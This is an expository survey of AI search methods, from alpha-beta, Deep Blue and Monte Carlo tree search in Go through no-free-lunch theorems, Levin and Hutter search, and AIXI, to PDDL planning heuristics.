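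Two further techniques use information gathered during the search and require no knowledge of chess strategy. A transposition table stores positions the program has examined, with the best move it found in each. If a different sequence of moves leads to the same position, the program can reuse the stored result or at least try the stored move first. The history heuristic records which moves were best elsewhere in the tree, so that the program can try them early.

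These guesses are very good. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested tournament programs for checkers, Othello and chess on 20 positions each. They measured how often the first move a program tried was enough to let it cut short its search of a position. Among the cutoffs at deeply searched positions, the first move was enough more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Close to the leaves, the figure was about 90 per cent for checkers and chess and 75 per cent for Othello. Since most positions in a tree are close to the leaves, better guesses could still reduce the search.

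Plaat and colleagues also measured how much a program can shrink the search tree by recognising repeated positions. In the best case, this reduced the tree by a factor of four for chess at a depth of nine moves, and by a factor of nine for checkers at a depth of fifteen.

Earlier researchers had reported chess programs that examined only 1.2 to 2.2 times the theoretical minimum number of positions, but Plaat and colleagues gave two reasons to treat these figures with caution. First, searching to an odd depth makes a program look more efficient than it is, because going from an even depth to an odd one mostly adds positions where the program must examine every move anyway, so examining them in a bad order does little harm. Second, the usual minimum was too high, because researchers calculated it using the first move that allowed a cutoff, even if another move would have allowed one with a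 smaller search.

### What the programmer has to supply

Brockington's version of minimax is two short functions that call each other. The programmer has to add only a generator of legal moves, a test for the end of the game, and a rule that scores a finished game. This is enough for noughts and crosses, because a computer can search to the end of every game.

A chess program cannot search every line of play to the end, because chess has about 10¹²³ legal sequences of moves, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012). The program therefore stops at some depth and scores the unfinished positions with an evaluation function. The simplest version adds up the player's pieces, traditionally with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total.

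A piece count can be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If the search ends just after White's queen takes a pawn, the count shows White a pawn ahead, even if Black can take the queen next. Programs therefore search past the normal depth until no important captures remain.

Most of a program's game-specific knowledge is in its evaluation function, and the search would be the same for checkers or Othello. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, minimax with alpha-beta is a general method for two-player games, and its power depends on how good an evaluation function someone can write.

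### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. *Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by its designers Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes a parallel computer with 30 nodes, each with 16 specially built chess chips. Software on the nodes searched the first part of the tree and handed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and evaluated the leaves.

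Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second, depending on the type of position, and averaged 126 million in its longer searches during the match. At that average rate, it would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes. Plain minimax, with 35 moves per position, would search between six and seven moves deep by examining the same number. Deep Blue searched all lines about twelve moves deep and followed some forcing sequences much further.

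Its evaluation function was equally elaborate, with each chip recognising about 8,000 patterns and adding up their values. Some patterns were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, while others concerned king safety, pinned or trapped pieces, or pawns with a clear path to promotion. Some values changed with the pieces left on the board, since an exposed king matters less when the opponent has little to attack it with. To save time, a chip first made a quick estimate from the pieces and their squares, and did the full calculation only if the result could affect the search.

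People had entered nearly all of this knowledge by hand. The designers worked through the evaluation terms in chess books and added others to correct known weaknesses of computer play. They gave this work priority over the speed of the individual chip. Grandmasters helped prepare a library of about 4,000 opening positions. The machine also had tables with the correct result for endgames with up to five pieces.

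Deep Blue is often described as a brute-force machine, which is fair given that Newell and Simon credited grandmasters with examining a hundred branches or fewer. But we can't tell from its matches against Kasparov how much of its strength came from speed. An earlier version lost to him in 1996 by 4 points to 2. Before the second match, the team roughly doubled the search speed and redesigned the chips to recognise more patterns, so either change, or both, could explain the better result. Alpha-beta search works for many games, but Deep Blue could not have played checkers because its designers had built the moves and evaluation of chess into the hardware.

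### Why Go needed something else

Go resisted this approach for decades. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Gelly and colleagues compare its size with that of chess:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Moves available per turn | 37 | about 200 |
| Turns in a typical game | 57 | about 300 |
| Possible positions | 10⁴⁷ | more than 10¹⁷⁰ |

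Go was difficult both because it has so many moves and because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. The best evaluation functions judged positions about as well as a beginner. Counting pieces works well in chess, but a Go player with less territory often has a better strategic position in return, and a stone can affect the outcome hundreds of moves later.

Monte Carlo tree search scores a position by playing it out to the end many times, with moves chosen partly at random, and averaging the results. For each simulation, or roll-out, the program needs only the rules and the winner.

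Without randomness in the choice of moves, every roll-out from a position would be the same game, and one bad move could make a winning position look lost. Averaging the results of varied roll-outs cancels some of these errors. It also distinguishes positions that are easy to win from those where only one precise sequence wins, which is useful against opponents who make mistakes.

The program doesn't spread its roll-outs evenly over the possible moves. It builds a tree by repeating four steps:

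1. Starting from the present position, it goes down the tree, choosing a move at each position according to the results so far.
2. When it leaves the tree, it plays the rest of the game with semi-random moves.
3. It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.
4. It adds the first new position to the tree.

The first step involves a dilemma. A program that always chose the move with the best record might discard a good move because of one unlucky game, while a program that kept trying every move equally would waste most of its time. Gamblers face the same choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a known solution to that problem and called the result UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In the form that Gelly and colleagues give, the program chooses the move a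 with the highest

W(a)/N(a) + C √(ln N / N(a)),

where N(a) is the number of times the program has tried the move, W(a) is the number of those games it won, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and C is a constant. The first term is the move's success rate. The second is a bonus for moves that the program has seldom tried.

In an example tree from Gelly and colleagues, one move has won 6 games out of 7, another 2 out of 3, and a third 0 out of 1, so N is 11. If C is 1, their scores are 1.44, 1.56 and 1.55. The program tries the second move next, although the first has won a larger share of its games. If it loses that game, the second move's score falls to 1.29 and the third's rises to 1.58, so it tries the third next. Each further try of a weak move reduces its bonus, and the program gradually spends most of its roll-outs on the good ones.

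Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a suitable constant, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They also compared UCT with alpha-beta on two sets of artificial games, one with two moves per position and a depth of twenty, the other with eight moves and a depth of eight. UCT found the correct move after examining about as many leaves as alpha-beta, and sooner if a small rate of error was acceptable. Simulation without the UCT rule kept making a significant number of mistakes.

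UCT's convergence guarantee is of limited practical use because convergence can take extremely long. UCT works best when shallow searches roughly predict the results of deeper ones. If a position looks good in nearly every random game but has one refutation, the program may need a huge number of roll-outs to find it.

Even so, Go programs improved greatly. Before 2006 the strongest conventional programs ranked at about 6 kyu on a popular Go server, a middling amateur level. By the time Gelly and colleagues wrote, the program Zen had reached 4 dan, which put it in the top 5 per cent of the server's roughly 30,000 ranked players. At nine ranks apart, the weaker player needs about nine extra stones at the start for an even game. Top professionals were still well ahead, and lost to programs on the full board only after giving them a start of several stones.

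These programs relied on more than the rules and random games. One of them, MoGo, used patterns written by Go experts to choose moves in its roll-outs, and a database of expert games to suggest which moves to examine first. It also assumed that a good move is often still good a few moves later, so it shared results between related positions. With this sharing, MoGo played best when C was zero, which removes the bonus that Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof requires. Stronger roll-outs did not always help, since a policy that is too predictable repeats its mistakes. Monte Carlo search removed the need for a hand-written evaluation function, but programs still benefited from knowledge about Go. Later systems such as AlphaZero learned that knowledge by training neural networks.

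### General game playing

Unlike MoGo's programmers, those who work on general game playing do not know which game their program will play. In 2005, researchers at Stanford University launched an annual competition in which a program receives the rules of a game, often an unfamiliar one, and has to play it without human help.

A central computer sends each program the rules in a logical language. For noughts and crosses, the rules would specify the cells, the empty starting board, when a player may mark a cell, how a move changes the board, when the game ends and what each result is worth. A start clock gives the program between a few seconds and a few minutes to study the rules, and a play clock then limits the time for each move.

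Świechowski and Mańdziuk explain in *Specialized vs. Multi-Game Approaches to AI in Games* that the language has no built-in idea of a board, a piece or even addition. The organisers can also disguise the names, so a program cannot recognise chess from the word "pawn".

The first two champions were designed to work out an evaluation function from the rules. ClunePlayer, which won in 2005, looked for quantities in the rules that seemed related to the final score and changed steadily during play. It combined these with the number of moves available to each player and an estimate of how close the game was to ending. FluxPlayer, the 2006 champion, measured how nearly a position met the conditions for winning. If a player needs three marks in a line, for example, a line with two marks counts as partly complete. Both programs used these evaluations in a conventional search.

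Every champion from 2007 to 2013 used Monte Carlo tree search instead. CadiaPlayer won three times, and Ary and TurboTurtle won twice each. Świechowski and Mańdziuk argue that an evaluation function derived in a hurry will be wrong for some games and may steer the program towards the wrong goal, while simulations don't favour any particular kind of game. Their own experiments partly support this. They played a version of their program with added general-purpose rules of thumb against one with plain UCT, in 270 matches for each of nine games. The added rules helped in most games, and the version with them scored 79 per cent at checkers. But they made the program worse at Pentago and Pilgrimage, where it scored 40 and 39 per cent.

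The breadth of general players puts them at several disadvantages. They must interpret the rules by logical inference, which is much slower than running code written for one game, so they examine fewer positions in the same time. They cannot prepare an efficient way to store positions because they do not know beforehand what a position will contain. They also lack the opening libraries and endgame tables that chess programs rely on, and have no time for long training. These disadvantages should put them far behind a good single-game program, but the championship results do not measure the gap because general players compete only with one another.

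### Games that need a different method

Minimax assumes two players with opposed interests, no chance events, no hidden information and known rules. If any of these assumptions is false, the program needs a different method.

Dice are the easiest to add. At each roll, the program averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the tree larger. Two dice can fall in 21 distinguishable ways, and a backgammon player typically has about 20 legal moves after each, so each turn has some 400 branches. The evaluation function must also be more precise. For minimax it only has to put positions in the right order, but an average depends on how much better one position is than another. Monte Carlo search can simply roll the dice in each simulation. Kocsis and Szepesvári designed UCT for problems with chance events and also tested it on a sailing problem with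 changing winds.

Hidden information causes more trouble for minimax. If a program represents rock-paper-scissors as a tree in which one player chooses first, minimax calculates the second player's best reply to each choice, so it scores the game as a certain loss for the first player. In reality, a player who chooses each option with a probability of one third breaks even on average. The solution is a set of probabilities, which minimax cannot find.

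In card games, some programs deal the unseen cards at random many times and search each deal as if all the cards were face up. This often works, but it assumes that a player can choose a different move for each deal, when the player can't tell the deals apart. It also leaves no reason to bluff. Poker programs instead calculate strategies for everything a player might know. In one widely used method, counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays against itself and increases the probability of actions that would have done better. Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of it in 2015 to find a practically unbeatable strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

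With three or more players, a single score per position is not enough. The usual extension gives each position one score per player and assumes that each player maximises their own. But a player who is certain to lose may be able to decide which of the others wins, and the rules give no reason to prefer one over another. The program then has to predict that player's choice, and it no longer has minimax's guarantee of a minimum result against any opponent. Alpha-beta also saves much less computation, because one player's gain need not be a particular opponent's loss.

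If the rules are unknown, a program cannot generate the moves to search. It must either learn from experience which actions lead to good results, or learn a model that predicts what each action will do and use that model to search, as MuZero does.

### How hard is chess in general?

Even when all of minimax's assumptions hold, there is a mathematical limit on how fast it or any other exact method can be. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces as the board grows, is complete for exponential time. Any algorithm that correctly decides who wins from every position must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with some power of n. The travelling salesman problem is known to be hard only if certain other problems are, but this result does not depend on such an assumption. The proof applies to chess without the fifty-move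 rule, which would end long games as draws. J. M. Robson later proved similar results for checkers and for Go under Japanese rules.

None of this applies directly to ordinary chess, because its board has a fixed size. A large enough computer could in principle solve chess, as Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007. They combined a search from the start of the game with a database of every position with ten pieces or fewer, and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The computations began in 1989, and checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. By Gelly and colleagues' figure, chess has more than 10²⁶ times as many, so chess programs still depend on judging positions they cannot search to the end.

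## Is there a search method that works on every problem?

General game players can play any game whose rules someone can write in their language, and A* can search any finite graph with non-negative edge weights. A method that worked efficiently on every problem would make specialised methods unnecessary. Mathematical results address whether such a method can exist. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all search methods have the same average performance over all possible problems. Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter described programs that solve very broad classes of problems nearly as fast as the best program for each. These results are compatible because problems without any pattern dominate the theorem's average, and because Levin's and Hutter's programs are fast only if one ignores enormous constants.

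### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) covers black-box search, in which a program searches a finite set X of candidates. An unknown objective function f gives each candidate a value from a finite set Y, and the program gets information about f only by evaluating candidates. It may use the values it has seen to choose the next candidate, and it never evaluates the same one twice. Its score depends only on the sequence of values it finds.

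Let N(a, m, k) be the number of functions on which program a has a score of k after m evaluations, out of all |Y|^|X| possible functions. For any two programs a and b, any m, any k and any way of scoring, the theorem is

N(a, m, k) = N(b, m, k).

If all functions are equally likely, every program has the same average score. Hill climbing then finds high values no faster on average than hill descending, and neither beats picking candidates at random.

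A case with four candidates is small enough to check by hand. Take four boxes, A, B, C and D, each containing 0 or 1, and a program that wants to find a 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill the boxes, which Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, set out in full. A program that opens the boxes in alphabetical order gets these results:

| Contents of A, B, C, D | Ways to fill the boxes | Boxes opened to find a 1 |
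|---|---|---|
| 1, then anything | 8 | 1 |
| 0, 1, then anything | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1, then anything | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | no 1 to find |

Any other order gives the same numbers. Choosing the next box based on what the earlier ones held does not help either. Suppose a program opens A, then opens B if A held a 1 and D if A held a 0. It finds two 1s in four of the sixteen cases, a single 1 in eight and none in four, the same as a program that always opens A and B. The contents of an open box give no information about a closed one, because every combination occurs equally often.

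The theorem has a counterpart for learning from examples. Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by testing each one on data held back from its training, a method called cross-validation. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that choosing the algorithm with the worst test results would work just as well when averaged over all possible functions. The preference for cross-validation therefore rests on an assumption about the world, which he says nobody has managed to formalise.

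### Why real problems are different

Wolpert and Macready assumed for theoretical reasons that all functions are equally likely, and accepted that no practitioner faces such a mixture of problems. Suppose instead that the contents of the boxes never decrease from A to D and at least one box holds a 1. The possibilities are then 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. A program that opens D first always finds a 1 immediately, while one that starts from A needs 2.5 openings on average.

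Igel and Toussaint show that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all programs perform equally if, and only if, shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. The four functions with a single 1 meet this condition, and every program needs an average of 2.5 openings to find the 1. The rising sequences do not meet it, since shuffling 0001 can give 1000. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions on four boxes, only 31 meet the condition.

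That count is weak evidence about real problems, which are not random sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that similar candidates usually have similar values. If a drug's effect changes gradually with the dose, for example, shuffling the effects among the doses would produce sudden jumps that never occur in practice.

But knowing that real problems have some structure is not enough to choose a method. If the contents of the boxes are as likely to fall from A to D as to rise, there is no reason to start at D rather than A. Wolpert and Macready argued more generally that a program benefits from structure only if its design reflects that particular structure. In their terms, its performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is given.

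The theorem covers only black-box programs, so it also leaves out many of the methods in use. A black-box program cannot see inside the objective function, as *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains, whereas a route planner uses the map. Wolpert and Macready excluded branch and bound, which travelling salesman solvers rely on, because it uses the costs of partial solutions to discard those that cannot lead to the best answer.

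A more ambitious reply is that a single preference for simple patterns might suit nearly all real problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than itself, so a typical random dataset has no pattern to learn. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays as images, then trained neural networks designed for image recognition on them. The networks learned patterns that held for new data, although the tables had no spatial structure.

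This is good evidence that one learning method can serve many fields. It doesn't refute the theorem, because a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which functions are likely. Wolpert makes this objection to earlier attempts of this kind. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, agree that learning must start from some such bias. Their example is an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, but of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit the data, equally many map 0 to each of the nineteen possible values. Past success with simple guesses cannot justify the next one without a further assumption, because predicting which functions will come up is another learning problem to which the theorem applies.

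For search, unlike prediction, even a correct preference for simplicity may give little help. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) weighted functions by their simplicity and proved that some programs then do better than others. However, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This is because some functions are 0 everywhere except at one point, like the combination safe that Newell and Simon described. Such a function can be described simply by giving the position of the point, but finding that point among a million candidates takes about 500,000 tries on average. Everitt and colleagues did not think this result should discourage anyone, because the constant in their bound may be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

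*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more broadly from the no-free-lunch results that no notion of general learning is independent of the distribution of tasks. That is correct, but only a limited objection to general AI. A machine with the range of human intelligence would only have to handle the problems that arise in our world, and people do this without being good at guessing patternless functions.

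### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin described a method for any problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. In factoring, for example, it may be hard to find two numbers whose product is a given large number, but it is easy to check them by multiplying. Levin's method runs every possible program on the problem and checks each one's output.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two programs. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both at half speed and stop when either succeeds, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. With infinitely many programs, equal shares are impossible, so a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the time. The programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the shares to no more than 1.

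The slowdown follows directly. If p needs t steps to find and check an answer, and gets one step in every 2^(l(p)), the search finishes after at most about

2^(l(p)) × t

steps. It may finish sooner if another program succeeds first. The user does not need to know p, or even that it exists.

A computer can do this without running infinitely many programs at once. In phase i, it runs each program p shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, then increases i by one and starts again. A 3-bit program that needs 5 steps first gets enough in phase 6, when it is allowed 8. Each phase takes at most 2^i steps in total, so the search finds the answer within 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps, compared with 2³ × 5 = 40 in the idealised version. Running the search in phases never takes more than four times as many steps as the idealised version.

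The factor 2^(l(p)) depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. If some program solves problems of size n in n² steps, universal search takes a constant times n², and O(...) notation omits the constant. In this sense its order of growth is optimal. But for a program of 100 bits the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 40,000 years to run a single step of that program.

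Trying every possible answer of n bits, at one step per try, takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Universal search becomes faster in this example when 2¹⁰⁰ × n² is less than 2ⁿ, which happens once n reaches 114. By then, both methods need more than 10³⁴ steps, so universal search's optimal order of growth makes a difference only to problems that neither method could finish.

Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, notes that the concept of optimal search ignores constant factors, and infers that people must have efficient and fairly universal guessing algorithms built in.

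Practical versions restrict the programs they consider. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes methods that are optimal only within a limited search space and have very small slowdown factors. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Jürgen Schmidhuber made universal search usable by choosing the programming language carefully, ordering training problems from easy to hard, and reusing pieces of earlier solutions. His system learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi with up to 30 discs after practising on simpler tasks. Much of the gain came from human knowledge, because people chose the language and the sequence of tasks.

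### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's method works poorly when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. For instance, the obvious way to check the product of two n-by-n matrices is to multiply them again. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that avoids this by searching for proofs that a program is correct, so the program's answers need no checking.

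Hutter's algorithm starts with a slow program that solves the problem, or a formal specification of it, and divides its time between three processes:

- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, lists all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the right answer within a time bound t_p, it adds p to a list.
- Another 10 per cent goes to calculating the time bounds of the listed programs for the input x.
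- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program with the lowest known bound, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, restarting each time and switching whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p do not depend on x. The factor of 5 comes from the restarts. The last run may be up to twice as long as t_p(x), and all the runs together take less than twice as long as the last one, which makes four times t_p(x). Since they get only 80 per cent of the computer's time, this becomes 4 / 0.8 = 5.

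The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen found one that takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method takes only a constant times n² log n. If one does, and someone could prove its correctness and speed, Hutter's algorithm would already take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices.

"Large enough" can mean very large. The first process has to go through all the shorter proofs before it reaches the right one, so c_p grows as 2 to the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of text, Hutter's bound on c_p exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. The other constant is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), where l(t_p) is the length of the program that calculates the time bound. This constant matters less when the time bound is quick to calculate, but it has the same kind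 of exponential factor as Levin search.

Hutter noted that for repeated use the program could remember its place in the list of proofs and incur c_p only once. This makes the proof search a form of preprocessing, like building a contraction hierarchy, but nobody could perform enough matrix multiplications to make up for 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and asked whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow at practical sizes. Judging by his own algorithm, it seems to, though he allowed that people might not have found better ones yet.

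The method also needs a formal specification, so it can't be used for a request such as "write a good novel". It excludes any program that has no proof of correctness. This restriction is necessary because Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of longer and faster ones.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. At each step the agent chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It aims to maximise the total reward up to some final step m.

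AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program. It considers every program q that fits its experience so far and gives it a weight of 2^(−l(q)), so that shorter programs count for more. This way of predicting is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff. At step k, AIXI chooses the action aₖ with the highest value of

Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w,

where each Σ adds over the possible percepts, each max picks the best next action, and w is the total weight of all programs that would produce the percepts e₁ to eₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. Apart from w, this is the calculation a game program uses when dice decide what happens after its own moves.

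No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when environments have these weights, because AIXI is defined to maximise it. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the weights depend on program lengths, which vary with the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI expect permanent punishment for any departure from a fixed plan, so it never explores or learns otherwise. AIXI is also incomputable. Finding all the programs that fit its experience would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in general.

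Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXI-tl, considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an estimate of its future reward, and AIXI-tl accepts only programs with a proof of limited length that they never overestimate it. It then takes the action of the accepted program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXI-tl performs at least as well as any agent within these limits that has such a proof. But each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, so allowing 100-bit programs brings back the factor of 10³⁰. The initial search for proofs also takes exponential time.

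Researchers have built much smaller approximations. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a family of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of previous ones, and replaced the full calculation with a version of UCT. Without knowing the rules, the agent learned to play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It played almost as well as possible on several of the smaller tasks but fell well short of that at Pac-Man. The work shows that one program can learn quite different tasks from experience. But the tasks were tiny, and the researchers chose a compact coding for each one, the number of past bits the model used and how far ahead it planned.

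### How much prior knowledge is worth

Levin's formula shows how much prior knowledge shortens a search. If a better programming language reduces the shortest fast program for a problem from 100 bits to 30, the slowdown falls from about 10³⁰ to about a billion, because each bit saved halves it. Those 70 bits are knowledge about the problem that somebody has put into the language as useful instructions or subroutines. Bennett and Dietterich's designers do the same when they move knowledge into the generator.

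Ebtekar and colleagues apply a similar idea to prediction. Solomonoff induction can predict as well as any computable method, but only up to constants that become large when the other method is specialised and has background information. They therefore measure a program's length relative to the information a system already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can obtain it with a one-line command. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another method can predict better than this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the other method's code contains further information about the data.

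Their claim that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal is more speculative, and they call the evidence preliminary. The theorems about Levin's and Hutter's algorithms and AIXI support a narrower conclusion, that full generality is possible in principle for well-specified problems but requires an exponential amount of computation from a system that starts with no useful knowledge. The theorems do not imply that a general system must remain slow after it has acquired such knowledge.

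### Does worst-case hardness limit AI?

Some writers have used computational complexity to argue that AI can never become much more capable than people. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grew with the square of its level, an AI twice as capable as its designers could build one only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as those designers. The new AI would be about 70 per cent as capable as the one that built it, so each generation would achieve less than the last.

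*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, sets out this argument step by step and rejects nearly every premise. The square in Naam's calculation is an assumption and does not follow from any theorem. Results on NP-hardness concern methods that solve every instance exactly, including the hardest, and an AI rarely needs such a method. Companies plan deliveries with good approximate tours. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length.

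Special structure helps in the same way. Sorting n items by comparisons takes time proportional to n log n in the worst case, but a program written for whole numbers from a small range can count how often each one occurs and finish in time proportional to n. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that navigates badly to follow.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so it is a poor guide to the difference between two systems. An AI and a human may face the same exponential growth while one is a million times faster than the other. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that robots could defeat humanity without solving all NP problems quickly if their imperfect heuristics were better than the ones people inherited from evolution.

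These replies refute the claim that worst-case hardness by itself rules out highly capable AI, but they do not show that every useful problem has a good shortcut. Approximation does not help in guessing a cryptographic key, because a nearly correct key is worthless, and cipher designers try to make typical cases hard as well as the worst ones. A more intelligent attacker might have no better way to search for the key than anyone else. But the essay points out that intelligence agencies often get around strong encryption without solving the hard problem, by stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post or exploiting faulty software.

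## Can a general system produce its own specialised heuristics?

Knowledge about a problem greatly reduces the computation a general search needs. In most of the systems described so far, people supplied that knowledge. Deep Blue's designers, for example, entered thousands of chess patterns by hand. But a program can also derive a heuristic from the description of a problem. Planning programs have done this since the 1990s, and language models now write heuristics as computer code.

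### A delivery problem in PDDL

A domain-independent planner reads a formal description of any planning problem in a standard language and searches for a plan. The usual language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A description consists of a domain, which defines the actions, and a task, which lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. For example, a van in town A might have to fetch a parcel from town C, where the only road goes through town B.

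```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (van-at ?to) (not (van-at ?from))))
(:action load
  :parameters (?p ?town)
  :precondition (and (parcel-at ?p ?town) (van-at ?town))
  :effect (and (in-van ?p) (not (parcel-at ?p ?town))))
(:action unload
  :parameters (?p ?town)
  :precondition (and (in-van ?p) (van-at ?town))
  :effect (and (parcel-at ?p ?town) (not (in-van ?p))))

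(:objects a b c p1)
(:init (road a b) (road b a) (road b c) (road c b)
       (van-at a) (parcel-at p1 c))
(:goal (parcel-at p1 a))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are placeholders that the planner replaces with objects. An action is possible when its preconditions hold. Its effects add some facts and delete others, and "not" marks the deletions. For example, driving from A to B adds the fact that the van is at B and deletes the fact that it is at A. The shortest plan has six actions: drive to B, drive to C, load, drive to B, drive to A, unload.

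### Ignoring what actions delete

To estimate how many actions a plan needs, the planner can remove every deletion from the actions and solve the easier problem that remains, a method called delete relaxation. A van that drives from A to B is then in both towns at once. Four actions are enough: drive to B, drive to C, load the parcel there, and unload it at A, where the van still is. The planner therefore estimates four actions for the original problem, which actually takes six.

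The cost of an optimal relaxed plan is an admissible estimate, because any plan for the original problem also works when actions delete nothing. Many other heuristics come from relaxing a problem. Straight-line distance is the length of the shortest route for a driver who can leave the road. The row-and-column estimate for the tile puzzle is the exact number of moves needed if tiles could slide over one another.

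Without deletions, facts only accumulate, so the planner never has to consider alternative states. With 20 parcels and three towns, there are 83 possible facts but about 3.3 trillion states, since each parcel can be in any town or in the van. The planner can find a relaxed plan by adding facts until the goal appears. But finding an optimal relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so planners usually use an approximation.

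Suppose the van has to fetch three parcels from C, which takes ten actions. The shortest relaxed plan has eight. One approximation estimates how many actions each precondition and goal needs, then uses only the highest estimate among an action's preconditions and the highest among the goals. It gives 4, the number of actions for a single parcel, and is always admissible. Another adds the estimates up as if the preconditions and goals were independent. It gives 12, because it counts the drive to C once for each parcel. The FF heuristic, named after the planner in which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel introduced it, quickly constructs a relaxed plan and counts its actions. Here it gives 8, but in other problems its plan may not be the shortest relaxed plan, and it may overestimate.

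*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) compares these heuristics on 720 tasks, with up to 30 minutes for each. It uses greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, regardless of the path taken to reach it.

| Heuristic | Admissible? | Estimate for three parcels (true cost 10) | Tasks solved out of 720 |
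|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 116 |
| Maximum | yes | 4 | 153 |
| FF | no | 8 | 350 |
| Additive | no | 12 | 352 |

Overestimating does little harm here because greedy search uses the heuristic only to rank states by how close they look to the goal. Gestrin and Seipp point out that the comparison disadvantages admissible heuristics, because these are designed to guarantee an optimal plan.

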